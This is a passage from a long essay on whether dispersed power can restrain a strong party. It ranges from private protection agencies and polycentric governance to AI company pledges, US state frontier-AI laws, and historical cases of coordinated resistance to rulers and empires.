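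There is some historical evidence on both sides. Before the United States had antitrust laws, which prohibit firms from conspiring against competition, banks formed clearinghouses to settle payments among themselves. These associations inspected their members and could fine or expel them. Caplan and Stringham cite the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran one. Members complained that it was high-handed, some of them founded a rival, and many of the Suffolk's clients switched when the rival opened in 1858. This shows that members of a domineering network can escape if enough of them leave together. It is weaker evidence that a single bank could have left alone, since customers would have taken its departure or expulsion as a warning.

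Caplan and Stringham also cite Visa and MasterCard, whose thousands of member banks competed vigorously for customers. In 1993 Caplan had acknowledged that antitrust law might explain the competition within each network. That doubt gained some support in 2003, when a US federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Visa and MasterCard rules that barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. Under Visa's rule, a bank that issued them would lose its membership. Cowen had predicted this sort of behaviour, and government intervention was needed to stop it.

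### Young Guns

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, conceded that fixing prices takes more cooperation than arbitrating disputes, but denied that agreeing to arbitrate is as simple as agreeing to drive on the right. They described a dispute in which two agencies, Able and Baker, each decide whether to challenge the other or back down. Each does best if it challenges and the other backs down, and both do worst if they fight. There are two stable outcomes, one in which Able backs down and one in which Baker does, and nothing in the game ensures that the agency in the wrong backs down. Since customers prefer an agency that wins, the strong agencies would grow and the market would become more concentrated.

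An arbitrator can improve on this by looking at the evidence and announcing which agency should back down. But if Baker expects Able to challenge regardless of the ruling, Baker's best move is still to give way. To make rulings effective, the agencies need rules for choosing and replacing arbitrators, for admitting members, and for punishing or expelling a member that ignores a decision. Cowen and Sutter argued that a network with all these procedures could easily use them to keep out competitors.

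Cowen and Sutter imagined a new agency, Young Guns. The members of the network vote not to admit it and forbid one another to arbitrate with it. Young Guns must then fight over every dispute or give in, and neither will impress its clients. Able, a member of the network, might be tempted to avoid a fight by making a private deal with Young Guns, which is the sort of cheating that Caplan expected to break a cartel. Cowen and Sutter gave several reasons why Able might refuse. The network could expel it. If Able backed down, its customers might move to a tougher member, and if it stood firm, the other members might help it fight. The network could also refuse to employ any arbitrator who took Young Guns's cases, and a hearing before an arbitrator is easier to detect than a secret discount.

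More subtly, the network could offer Young Guns an arbitrator with instructions to favour the members, giving the newcomer just enough in each case to avoid a war. It could also coerce its own members. If a two-thirds vote was enough to expel an agency, members that banned drugs could order an agency that permitted drugs to change its law. That agency's clients would then be under a law they had paid to avoid, and moving to another member would not help.

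The weakest step in this account is the one from excluding rivals to ruling. Cowen and Sutter acknowledged that expelling a member is costly, that several members might leave at once, and that price cuts may be hard to detect. They thought the cartel could solve these problems by turning its fees into taxes, because rivals can't use discounts to win over people who are forced to pay. They rightly called this step more speculative. An agency that tried to tax would need force, which would be expensive wherever people had their own weapons or could hire other armed firms.

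Their historical examples support the claim about exclusion better than the claim about government. They noted that medieval merchant guilds, first organised to protect traders, often restricted entry to benefit existing members. They also described how American colleges formed the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in the early 1900s to reduce violence in football. The colleges needed an organisation to write rules and identify schools that broke them. In 1952 the NCAA approved punishments for schools that paid their players. A rival association failed to weaken its control, but antitrust lawsuits did much more, and a settlement that a federal judge approved in June 2025 let colleges start paying their athletes directly. In more than a century, the NCAA never came close to becoming a government.

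Cowen and Sutter's broadest evidence is that governments exist everywhere, which suggests that anarchy does not last but does not show that cooperation among protectors destroys it. Benson (1999), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance and the Emergence of the State*, proposed that some people are better at violence than at other work, and that they develop rules and institutions to coordinate extortion. If most states began this way, the universality of government is little evidence of what would happen to a peaceful arbitration network, except that the network would need to defend itself against such people.

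Another reply is that people's beliefs determine whether they use cooperation to coerce others. A Mises Daily essay criticises Cowen and Sutter for using the Nazis as an example of dangerous cooperation while overlooking the role of ideology. Caplan thought people could be both principled citizens and profit-seeking managers, so the same population might support public causes and still undercut a cartel. This may well be true of many people, but a network that depends on its members' principles is safe only while new members share those principles, and Cowen's argument requires only enough unprincipled agencies to win a vote.

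### Who can be shut out

The dispute depends mainly on whether the other members can together shut one member out. If they can, having many agencies offers little protection, because each one has to stay on good terms with the rest. Otherwise, price-cutters survive, newcomers like Young Guns find somebody to deal with, and small agencies can offer the same peaceful settlements as large ones.

The answer depends on the network. Expulsion is a weak threat when members earn most of their living elsewhere, as Caplan's economist does, when the remaining members would lose by keeping the ban, or when there are enough outsiders to form their own network. Among the forty towns, one with a good inland market could ignore the league, but one that sold everything it made to the other thirty-nine would have to do whatever they agreed.

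Caplan's distinction answers much of Cowen's criticism of private peacekeeping, but it helps less if a network is meant to restrain a powerful outsider. The harbour company can offer any town a private discount for breaking the boycott. If the boycott is costly and the discount is large enough, each town does better by accepting, whatever the others do, just as each agency does better by cutting its price in the second table. A league that relied only on self-enforcing cooperation would probably never become a cartel, but it would probably also lose to the company. The Hansa began to win against Bruges when it could credibly threaten to exclude towns that did not cooperate. Von der Fehr and Harbord doubted that merchants always needed such discipline, but where a boycott does need it, the members must accept a power they could also use against one another.

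### Private law under antitrust rules

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to keep the private agencies but restrict their power to collude. He agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them, and he thought Caplan might be right that protection networks would be weak. But he sided with Cowen on the main point. Because the harm from successful collusion could be very large and the benefits of fully private law were uncertain, he thought even a small chance of collusion would put most people off.

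Hanson suggested that people should buy law, courts and enforcement from competing firms, while a central government enforced antitrust rules against those firms. The same government would defend the country from invasion, because both tasks require the ability to defeat organised armed groups. He compared this arrangement with how governments regulate private firms in most other industries.

The hardest part would be writing a rule that prohibits collusion but allows arbitration, because the same meetings and contracts can serve both. The rule could require every agency to arbitrate with any law-abiding newcomer on the terms it gives existing members. That would prevent the tactic the network used against Young Guns. But somebody would have to decide which newcomers were law-abiding, and the established agencies would have an incentive to call every competitor an outlaw.

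Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. An ordinary antitrust regulator can fine a credit-card company without expecting armed resistance, but Hanson's regulator would face armed firms that might unite against it. It would need to be stronger than any alliance they were likely to form, or to act before the alliance was complete. A body with that much force could impose its own will on everyone else.

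Hanson recognised the objection that such a government might not confine itself to defence and antitrust. He answered that public opinion roughly limits what governments do, and that people who saw these as the only legitimate functions would resist any visible move into others. He also thought that if people wanted a larger government, they would get one even under private law, because agencies would start behaving like governments to satisfy their customers. This is a fair reply to anarchists, who also rely on public opinion, but it is weaker against gradual abuse of powers the government already had. Hanson expected the government to have a lot of slack over the details of defence, including how many soldiers it kept.

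## The case for many authorities under shared, enforceable rules

Hanson's scheme depends on one government that could defeat any alliance of armed firms. People in an older tradition agree that somebody must enforce common rules, but they would split the job among many authorities with overlapping responsibilities. Anyone wronged by one authority could then appeal to another, and an authority that tried to rule the rest would have to overcome all of them. They accept some compulsion, since members can't opt out of a common rule whenever it becomes inconvenient.

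### From Montesquieu to the Ostroms

The French political philosopher Montesquieu thought that small republics fell to foreign armies and large ones decayed from within. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he proposed a confederate republic, in which small republics keep their own governments but join for defence. He argued that a would-be tyrant could hardly have the same influence in every member state, and that if he took over one of them, the others could put him down with forces he did not control.

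Suppose the harbour company made its manager mayor for life of one coastal town. The other thirty-nine towns would have their own militias and a reason to use them, because the company could do the same to them. Proudhon also hoped self-governing provinces would defeat a coup in the capital, but Montesquieu's confederation gave its members more authority over one another. His model, the league of ancient Lycia, had a common council that chose the judges and magistrates of its twenty-three towns.

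Confederations have had mixed success in disciplining their members. In 1847 the Swiss confederation ordered seven cantons to dissolve a separate military league, and its army defeated them in less than a month. About a hundred people died. In June 1866 the assembly of the German Confederation voted to mobilise troops against Prussia, one of its two strongest members. Prussia declared the confederation dissolved, beat Austria and its allies in seven weeks, and annexed several of the states that had fought against it. Montesquieu's remedy works only if the other members are stronger than the offender and willing to fight.

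James Madison, defending the proposed United States Constitution in *Federalist* 51 (1788), argued that each branch of government needed the means to defend itself and that its members needed a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The Constitution would divide power between the federal government and the states, and each would divide its share among separate branches. A president who wanted to rule alone would need money from Congress, whose members would lose their own importance by giving in. This motive is weaker when the president's party controls Congress, as the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes pointed out in 2006, because members may care more about their party than about their institution.

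Madison also worried about local tyranny. He thought that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majority would oppress the minority so often that people would soon demand an independent power to stop it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent federal soldiers so that they could attend. A purely voluntary federation has no higher authority that can intervene in this way, which is why the towns downstream of Bookchin's Troy had nowhere to appeal.

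Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited the United States in the 1830s, added private associations to the list of authorities. According to Alex Chalmers in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Tocqueville thought it useful that each association had only limited dealings with its members, because a person could belong to a church, a trade body and a town at once and appeal from one to another. Tocqueville expected that without these groups the state would take over their work. Its power would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", and it would keep citizens in a kind of permanent childhood.

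Vincent Ostrom, who later wrote a book on Madison's theory, turned this tradition into something researchers could measure. McGinnis describes studies of policing in American metropolitan areas in which residents of more polycentric areas reported feeling safer and having better relations with the police. Overlapping authorities can also make an official easier to stop, but McGinnis notes a serious drawback. Where many bodies share responsibility, residents may not know which official to blame for a bad result, and so find it harder to remove anyone from office.

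### The farmers of Valencia

Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that any of them could ruin, such as a fishery, a forest or a river. Many economists expected users to take too much unless a government took control or somebody divided the resource into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had avoided overuse, some for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight "design principles" that the lasting ones tended to share. One of her main cases was the farmland around Valencia, Spain, where farmers have shared the water of the River Turia for close to a thousand years.

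| Design principle | In Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Only certain land has a right to canal water |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Farmers take water in a fixed order, with different rules for droughts, and pay towards upkeep |
| Users can help change the rules | Farmers on each canal elect its chief officer |
| Monitors who answer to the users | The canal's guards and the farmers themselves watch for cheating |
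| Penalties that start small | Fines depend on the offence and the circumstances |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A weekly court sits without lawyers |
| Outside governments accept the users' right to organise | Kings and later Spanish law recognised the farmers' customs |
| Larger systems built in layers | Canal communities govern themselves, with a joint court above them |

When farmers take turns drawing water, cheating is easy to spot because the next in line wants the water and will notice if the neighbour ahead takes too long. Much of the monitoring therefore takes no extra effort. A small fine is often enough, because the offender learns that people are watching and everyone else is reassured that they are not fools for obeying.

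Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, the water court, which has met on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral for at least five centuries. Its judges are the canals' elected officers. The officer whose canal is involved does not judge the case, and the others decide it on the spot under that canal's rules. After the hearings, the same officers can meet to agree on measures for all the canals when the river is low. The court has authority over every canal, but the canals run it jointly, so it is a good small model of the arrangement Montesquieu had in mind.

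In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of communities managing natural resources and found that Ostrom's principles generally held up, with some refinements. But her book covered only resources that each lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 people depending heavily on them. These users wanted the resource to last, and they could punish one another without weapons. A Valencian farmer who defies the court risks losing water, and cannot take the land elsewhere.

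None of this tests whether the principles could restrain an armed rival. The seventh principle requires outside governments to leave the community's institutions alone, but it gives the community no way to make them do so. Governments can weaken a community even without military force. Ostrom classed some fishing communities in Nova Scotia as fragile because Canadian officials did not recognise their local rules. According to McGinnis, she concluded that a self-governing community would probably last only as part of a wider polycentric system, with several ways to make decisions and settle conflicts at different levels.

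### Voluntary agreements and the state behind them

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf noticed in the 1990s that governments often let industries and interest groups negotiate their own rules, and that the talks went better when the government could impose a solution if they failed. He called this the shadow of hierarchy. Suppose an industry would pay $4 million to follow its own code and $10 million to follow a law. If it expects Parliament to pass the law whenever there is no code, adopting the code saves it $6 million. If the chance of a law is below 40 per cent, the law's expected cost is less than $4 million, and the industry does better by waiting. In a 2008 study of new forms of governance in the European Union, Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl asked when a legislature's threat to act was believable.

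This raises a problem for countries whose governments can't enforce much, because they most need voluntary arrangements and are least able to threaten action if those arrangements fail. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, in *Governance without a State: Can It Work?* (2010), argued that other pressures sometimes take the state's place. A foreign government or an international organisation may impose conditions, or companies may provide a service because nobody else will and their business would suffer without it. In South Africa, car manufacturers paid for HIV programmes partly because they could not easily replace skilled workers who fell ill. Reputation and shared norms can matter too. Steffek, Deloffre and colleagues, in *It's ordered chaos*, argue that norms and everyday practices give polycentric systems much more order than their formal institutions suggest.

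A statistical study by Melissa Lee, Gregor Walter-Drop and John Wiesel (2014) also found no consistent link between the strength of a state and the delivery of public services. This is a real problem for the view that voluntary governance always needs a state behind it. But providing a clinic is much easier than restraining someone powerful, because few people will fight to stop a clinic from opening. The car manufacturers were already the strongest party in the arrangement and were helping themselves as well as their workers. The medieval merchants are a better example of weaker parties restraining a stronger one without a state above both, and they relied on severe penalties of their own.

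### The enforcer as the danger

A radical critic can accept all of this and still object that the enforcer of the common rules is the concentration of power to fear. Hanson's armed regulator raised the same worry, and history gives some grounds for it. After the Swiss confederation won its war in 1847, the country adopted a constitution in 1848 that gave its central government far more power. In July 1932, German Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia, the largest state, and in January 1934 the Nazis abolished the state parliaments.

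AI policy offers a much milder example. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the American company Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take the models offline to comply, although it thought the security concern did not justify the step. Many people who want governments to be able to shut down a dangerous model would also worry about how quickly one government did it, and about the foreign customers who had no vote.

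Defenders of divided power answer that the enforcer need not be a single body. In Valencia, canal officers enforce the rules jointly, and in Montesquieu's confederation the members supply the troops. This is partly right, but the Spanish state backs Valencia's water court, and a centre with no army of its own can be unable to restrain a powerful member, as the German Confederation was with Prussia in 1866. If the centre does have an army, the members keep their power only if they can still refuse its demands. They have a better chance if they collect their own taxes and run their own courts and police, though Prussia had all three in 1932 and its government still gave way without a fight when the national government removed it.

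### Pledges and laws for AI companies

Current attempts to govern AI companies include voluntary pledges and enforceable rules. On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

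Four months earlier, Illinois had followed California and New York in adopting a law for the largest AI developers. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the law's main duties.

| | Paris Call | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that choose to sign | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue |
| Outside checks | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
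| Serious incidents | General promise to share information | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalty for breach | None | The state attorney general can go to court |

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call, but he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. The American chemical industry's experience supports his view. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. Weak performers may have joined for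 the good publicity, and penalties would have discouraged them from doing so.

The Paris Call is only partly voluntary, however. Its signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the pledge would require more of them in a country with demanding standards. Law already seems to be shaping what companies volunteer to do. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to match the three states' requirements. The shadow of hierarchy would predict this, though OpenAI also supported the bill and two of the laws had already been enacted.

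Three states' laws can affect developers well beyond their borders. They apply to any sufficiently large developer whose models people there can use, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Because each state could make its own law, Illinois could also add annual audits, which New York had not required, without waiting for Congress.

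The federal government has tried to limit this independence. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws the government considered onerous. Colorado replaced its own AI law with a less demanding one in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. Illinois went ahead with its own law two months later.

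Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a compromise that fits the polycentric position almost exactly. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. Somebody would still have to decide which rules were stricter, and compliance costs might fall unevenly. At a debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers warned that inconsistent state laws could hit smaller businesses hardest. If he is right, having many regulators could help the biggest companies, although laws that apply only to very large developers mostly avoid this problem.

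These laws also have a narrow purpose. A company could publish every report and pass every audit while gaining control of one industry after another. Audits and whistleblower protections would make a seizure of power harder to hide, but the Illinois law's main duties would not let anyone remove those responsible.

Chalmers's proposal in the Cosmos Institute essay relies less on legislation. He wants expert institutions to govern the use of AI in their own fields. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools. Malpractice insurers could charge more when doctors ignored professional norms, and public purchasing officers could refuse systems that fell short of a profession's standards. An AI company would then have to satisfy many demanding customers and could not avoid their demands by capturing one regulator.

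He prefers this to community ownership of AI, partly because communities would need somebody to pay for computing power, set technical standards and settle disputes. He also thinks organised minorities would dominate community meetings. A similar complaint applies to professional bodies. One reader of the essay objected that taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs, whereas Ostrom's farmers and fishers wanted the resource they governed to survive.

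Chalmers's checks depend on the state more than he suggests. A licensing body's refusal matters to a doctor because practising without a licence is a crime. He leaves some tasks, such as protecting the most powerful models from theft, to governments, and concedes that no number of professional bodies can change the fact that a few companies control those models. A hospital can reject one supplier, but it has little bargaining power if it needs AI and the remaining suppliers behave the same way. A company or government that used its own models to stage a coup would not need customers, so buyers' refusals would not stop it.

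### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement between the three positions concerns five questions. One is whether many weaker parties can act together against a strong one when each is tempted to free ride. Proudhon expected them to, while Cowen feared what they would become if they succeeded. Montesquieu thought a confederation could organise them safely.

Even a united network may not survive attack or pressure from an outside army or a company that controls a chokepoint. If only a state can withstand another state, networks will need a state to protect them, and someone will have to restrain that state.

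Digital networks that start out decentralised may not stay that way. Their designers have often tried to write common rules into software so that no official has to enforce them.

Advanced AI could help rulers by replacing the soldiers and officials they have needed, or it could strengthen the groups that resist them.

Spreading dangerous capabilities may be worse than concentrating them. If thousands of groups can make a biological weapon, no single ruler controls it, but any one of those groups could use it. Preventing that may require the kind of strong central enforcer that anarchists fear most.

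## Whether many weaker parties can act together against a strong one

The forty towns could ruin the harbour company by withholding their cargo, so the company has a strong reason to stop them from agreeing to do this. One way is to rob some of the towns and share the money with the others. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this tactic in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) to explain why some rulers respect their citizens' rights when no higher authority makes them.

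### How a ruler divides two groups

Suppose the coast has only two groups of towns, North and South, and the company fails only if both resist. The numbers below come from the version of Weingast's game that the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). The company takes 6 from North. Of that, 3 is wasted, 1 goes to South, and the company keeps 2. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. Each cell gives the change in North's wealth, then in South's.

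| | South accepts | South resists |
|---|---|---|
| **North accepts** | −6, +1 | −6, 0 |
| **North resists** | −7, +1 | −1, −1 |

South does better by accepting, whatever North does. North can work this out, so it accepts too and loses 6 instead of 7. The company gains 2, but the coast as a whole, including the company, loses 3.

The company could also rob both groups at once. Each would then lose 6 if neither resisted, 7 if it resisted alone, and 1 if they resisted together, so each would resist if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. If the parties play only once, the game has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The company robs North in one, South in another and both in the third, and nobody resists in any of them.

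Weingast showed that the groups can do better if they expect the game to continue indefinitely. Each group resists every robbery, including a robbery of the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever lets a robbery pass, the cooperation ends and the company robs both from then on. For South, resisting on North's behalf means paying 1 and giving up a gift of 1. Accepting means losing 6 in every later period. Resistance pays when

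2 ≤ 6 × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is again the weight a party gives to the next period's income. This holds when δ is at least 0.25, so even quite impatient towns would resist. South need not care about North at all, because it protects North in order to have an ally later.

Endless robbery of North is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Patience makes joint resistance possible, but something else has to lead both groups to expect it. Weingast thought this was hard because people disagree about where a ruler's rightful powers end. North may see a new harbour tax as theft while South sees it as a fair charge for dredging.

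A publicly known limit, such as one in a constitution, can settle this in advance. If a charter forbids any harbour tax that both groups have not approved, South can't easily dismiss North's tax as a local matter, and North knows that South knows this. The charter gives each group a reason to expect the other to resist, even though it changes none of the numbers in the table.

Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories had largely gone along with Charles II when he attacked the strongholds of their rivals, the Whigs. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to bring an army. The following year Parliament listed acts that no monarch could lawfully commit, such as raising taxes without its consent. The list gave later monarchs a clearer idea of what would unite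 their opponents.

The same reasoning applies to the people who carry out a ruler's orders. An official who alone refuses an illegal order may lose his job, or worse, but a ruler can't easily replace every official. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights laws can coordinate officials' expectations if the laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the gist of them, knows that everyone else does, and so on. On this account, publicising a law can help restrain a government.

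Written limits still often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimated that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. They argued that a constitution survives when everyone with the power to overthrow it has an incentive not to. The economist Herschel Grossman similarly concluded in *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) that a self-enforcing constitution requires, among other things, that no party has a big advantage in a civil conflict. If the company's guards could beat North and South together, each group would lose 1 by resisting and achieve nothing, however clear the charter was.

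### The game with real players

Cason and Mui ran the game with 378 students at an American and an Australian university, in groups of one leader and two subordinates. They compared the results with those of 144 students from an earlier study, who had new partners in every round. The instructions used neutral words and labelled the choices with letters. Most players earned about the price of a good meal.

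Some leaders began by robbing both subordinates. In the first ten rounds, the victims defeated 69 per cent of these attempts by resisting together. The leaders learned from this, and from then on 95.5 per cent of their robberies had only one victim.

Playing repeatedly with the same people helped less than Weingast's model might suggest. Robberies became less frequent, but leaders still chose to divide their subordinates at least half the time. Cason and Mui explained that repetition also helps the leader, who can punish a subordinate for refusing a bribe. Of the eight-round games that ended in persistent robbery, nine began with the favoured subordinate resisting alone. In eight of those nine, the leader made that person the next victim.

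In one variant, the experimenters shuffled the subordinates' labels after every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Favoured subordinates then resisted significantly more often. In another, the two subordinates could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist. The messages weren't binding, but robberies fell substantially, and the favoured subordinate's message mattered most. Some people dislike a robbery enough to pay to stop it, and a message helps a victim find out whether the other subordinate is one of them. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), the same economists replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of robbery and resistance.

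The stakes in these experiments were tiny, nobody risked prison, and there were only two victims, whereas a real network may have dozens. Still, the results are a reason not to publicise everything. Victims need a public line so that they agree on what counts as an abuse, but they are safer if the strong party can't see who will be first to act on it. A town that acts by keeping its ships in port lacks this protection, because everyone can see them there.

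### When allies turn on one another

Weingast's two groups are safe once they have resisted together, but a coalition that defeats a strong party may then turn on its own members. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models this problem. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any coalition with more than half the total can expel everyone else, who then lose everything. The same can then happen among the winners, and nobody can enforce a promise to stop. A sensible party therefore joins a coalition only if it expects to survive the next round of expulsions.

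| Powers | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay | In any winning pair, the stronger would expel the weaker |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three smaller parties expel the 10 | They hold 12 of 22 and are stable by themselves |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The 13 rules alone | It holds 13 of 25 |
| 4, 4, 4 | Two expel the third | They hold 8 of 12, and neither can then expel the other |

Suppose three parties have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker parties could expel the strongest, since together they hold 7 of the 12 units. But the party with 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining 7 and could expel the party with 3, which foresees this and refuses. In every other pair, the weaker party refuses for the same reason, so all three stay.

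The party with a power of 10 is the strongest, but it can't find an ally. If it joined with the party with a power of 5, they would hold 15 of the total 22, but the stronger party could then expel the weaker one. The three smaller parties can trust one another more than any of them can trust the strongest, so they combine against it. This is balancing, in which weaker parties join forces to stop a stronger one from dominating them.

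The three smaller parties would also expel a party with a power of 11. If its power were 12, neither side would have more than half, and everybody would stay. With a power of 13, it would rule alone. In this model, then, a party that grows by about a fifth goes from being expelled to having complete control.

Parties with equal power can be less safe than parties with slightly unequal power. If three parties each have a power of 4, two can expel the third because neither needs to fear the other afterwards. If their powers were 3.9, 4 and 4.1, any pair would be unstable because the stronger party could expel the weaker, so all three would be safe. By the same logic, thirty-two of forty equal towns could expel the other eight and then remain together, because no group inside the thirty-two would be both large enough to expel the rest and stable afterwards.

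Making expulsion harder doesn't always help either. Suppose defenders have an advantage, so a coalition needs more than two-thirds of the power to expel anyone. Three parties with power 4 each are now safe, because any two hold exactly two-thirds. But in the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the 4 and the 5 together hold 9 of the 12, which is enough to expel the 3. Neither could then expel the other.

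The model makes the harsh assumptions that parties lose nothing by fighting, that power changes only through expulsion, and that betrayal doesn't damage a party's reputation. Towns that live by trading with one another lose trade when they expel a neighbour, so they have a reason for restraint that the model leaves out. It therefore fits a circle of generals or armed agencies better than a trading league. Even so, it exposes a gap in the usual argument for dispersed power, whose advocates ask whether the weak can defeat the strong but seldom whether the winners will leave one another alone.

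### Bands that restrain their leaders

The longest record of weaker people combining against stronger ones comes from small societies. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that the members of these societies had made them egalitarian on purpose, whereas earlier anthropologists had mostly credited the environment or social conditions. He noted that egalitarian behaviour appeared in many different settings, and he examined ethnographic reports on 48 societies to see how people controlled their leaders. He called the pattern a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers acted together to dominate anyone who tried to dominate them.

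The penalties usually start small. A page on Boehm's work from SIUE, a university in Illinois, lists cool greetings, ridicule and open disobedience. A review of his later book in American Scientist adds ostracism and even execution, with examples from the Arctic to Australia. The study *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* also includes desertion by followers.

The anthropologist Richard Lee described an execution among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. After a man had killed several people, the community ambushed him in daylight. All the men shot poisoned arrows at him, and when he was dead the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears. Nobody could blame the killing on one family, so his relatives had no single target for revenge. Sharing the act solved the problem that Cason and Mui's players faced, where whoever resisted first was likely to become the next victim.

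Boehm's survey is good evidence that people without a state can restrain a bully, and have done so in very different places. It doesn't give a success rate, because he was looking for methods of control in societies already known for equality, which would exclude a band that had fallen under a tyrant. These groups also had advantages that larger ones lack. Everyone could see what a would-be chief was doing and hear what the others thought of it. A strong man had to sleep within reach of people with poisoned arrows, and he had no treasury to pay guards.

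### How often states have stopped an empire

States have no government over them and face a similar problem, and many scholars of international relations have expected them to balance against any state that grows too strong. European history seems to support this, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In a 2005 study of five centuries of European alliances, Jack Levy and William Thompson found that great powers tended to combine against the leading land power once it held about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength.

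William Wohlforth and colleagues tested whether this was true elsewhere in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). Specialists wrote eight case studies, which span more than two thousand years and include Assyria, Rome, ancient India and China before its unification. They found no general tendency towards balance, and in most cases a single power came to dominate for a long time.

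Free riding was one cause, as each threatened state hoped that others would fight. Many were also unsure which neighbour was the greatest danger. About a dozen kings in Syria and Palestine fought Assyria together at Qarqar in 853 BC, and their alliance held Assyria off for several years. Once the alliance broke up, Assyria could deal with them separately.

A ruler in ancient China used almost exactly the tactic Weingast describes. In 313 BC the state of Qin offered its rival Chu a large territory if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote two centuries later, Chu agreed, and Qin's envoy then claimed to have promised only a hundredth as much land. Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi stayed out of the fighting and was the last to fall.

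Wohlforth and his colleagues thought two other things did more to limit empires, neither of which depends on the victims' ability to cooperate. One was the difficulty of ruling conquered land. Each victory made a conqueror stronger only if it could tax and recruit its new subjects, as Qin did, rather than just plunder them. The other was geography, because new states at the edge of the known world sometimes grew strong enough to challenge an empire that had already beaten its old rivals.

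With only eight cases, a different selection might change the proportions. But the study makes Europe look more like an exception than the rule, and it weakens Proudhon's hope that a conqueror will stall if he must defeat many self-governing units one at a time.

### Unarmed campaigns against governments

Citizens who oppose their own government usually have fewer weapons than it does, so their success depends heavily on how many people take part. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it largely achieved its goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

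They attributed this to participation. Far more people can join a strike or march than a guerrilla war, and when they include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, those soldiers and officials become less willing to obey. Chenoweth also observed that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part in its largest event, or 350,000 people in a country of ten million. She later found exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain. The figure is also easy to misread as a target that ensures success, but a movement that can bring so many people onto the streets probably has the sympathy of many more.

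People also learn from marches what their neighbours think. In East Germany, many citizens hid their dislike of the government because they didn't know how many others shared it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. Everyone in the city then knew how large the opposition was, and knew that everyone else knew. Larger crowds followed, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

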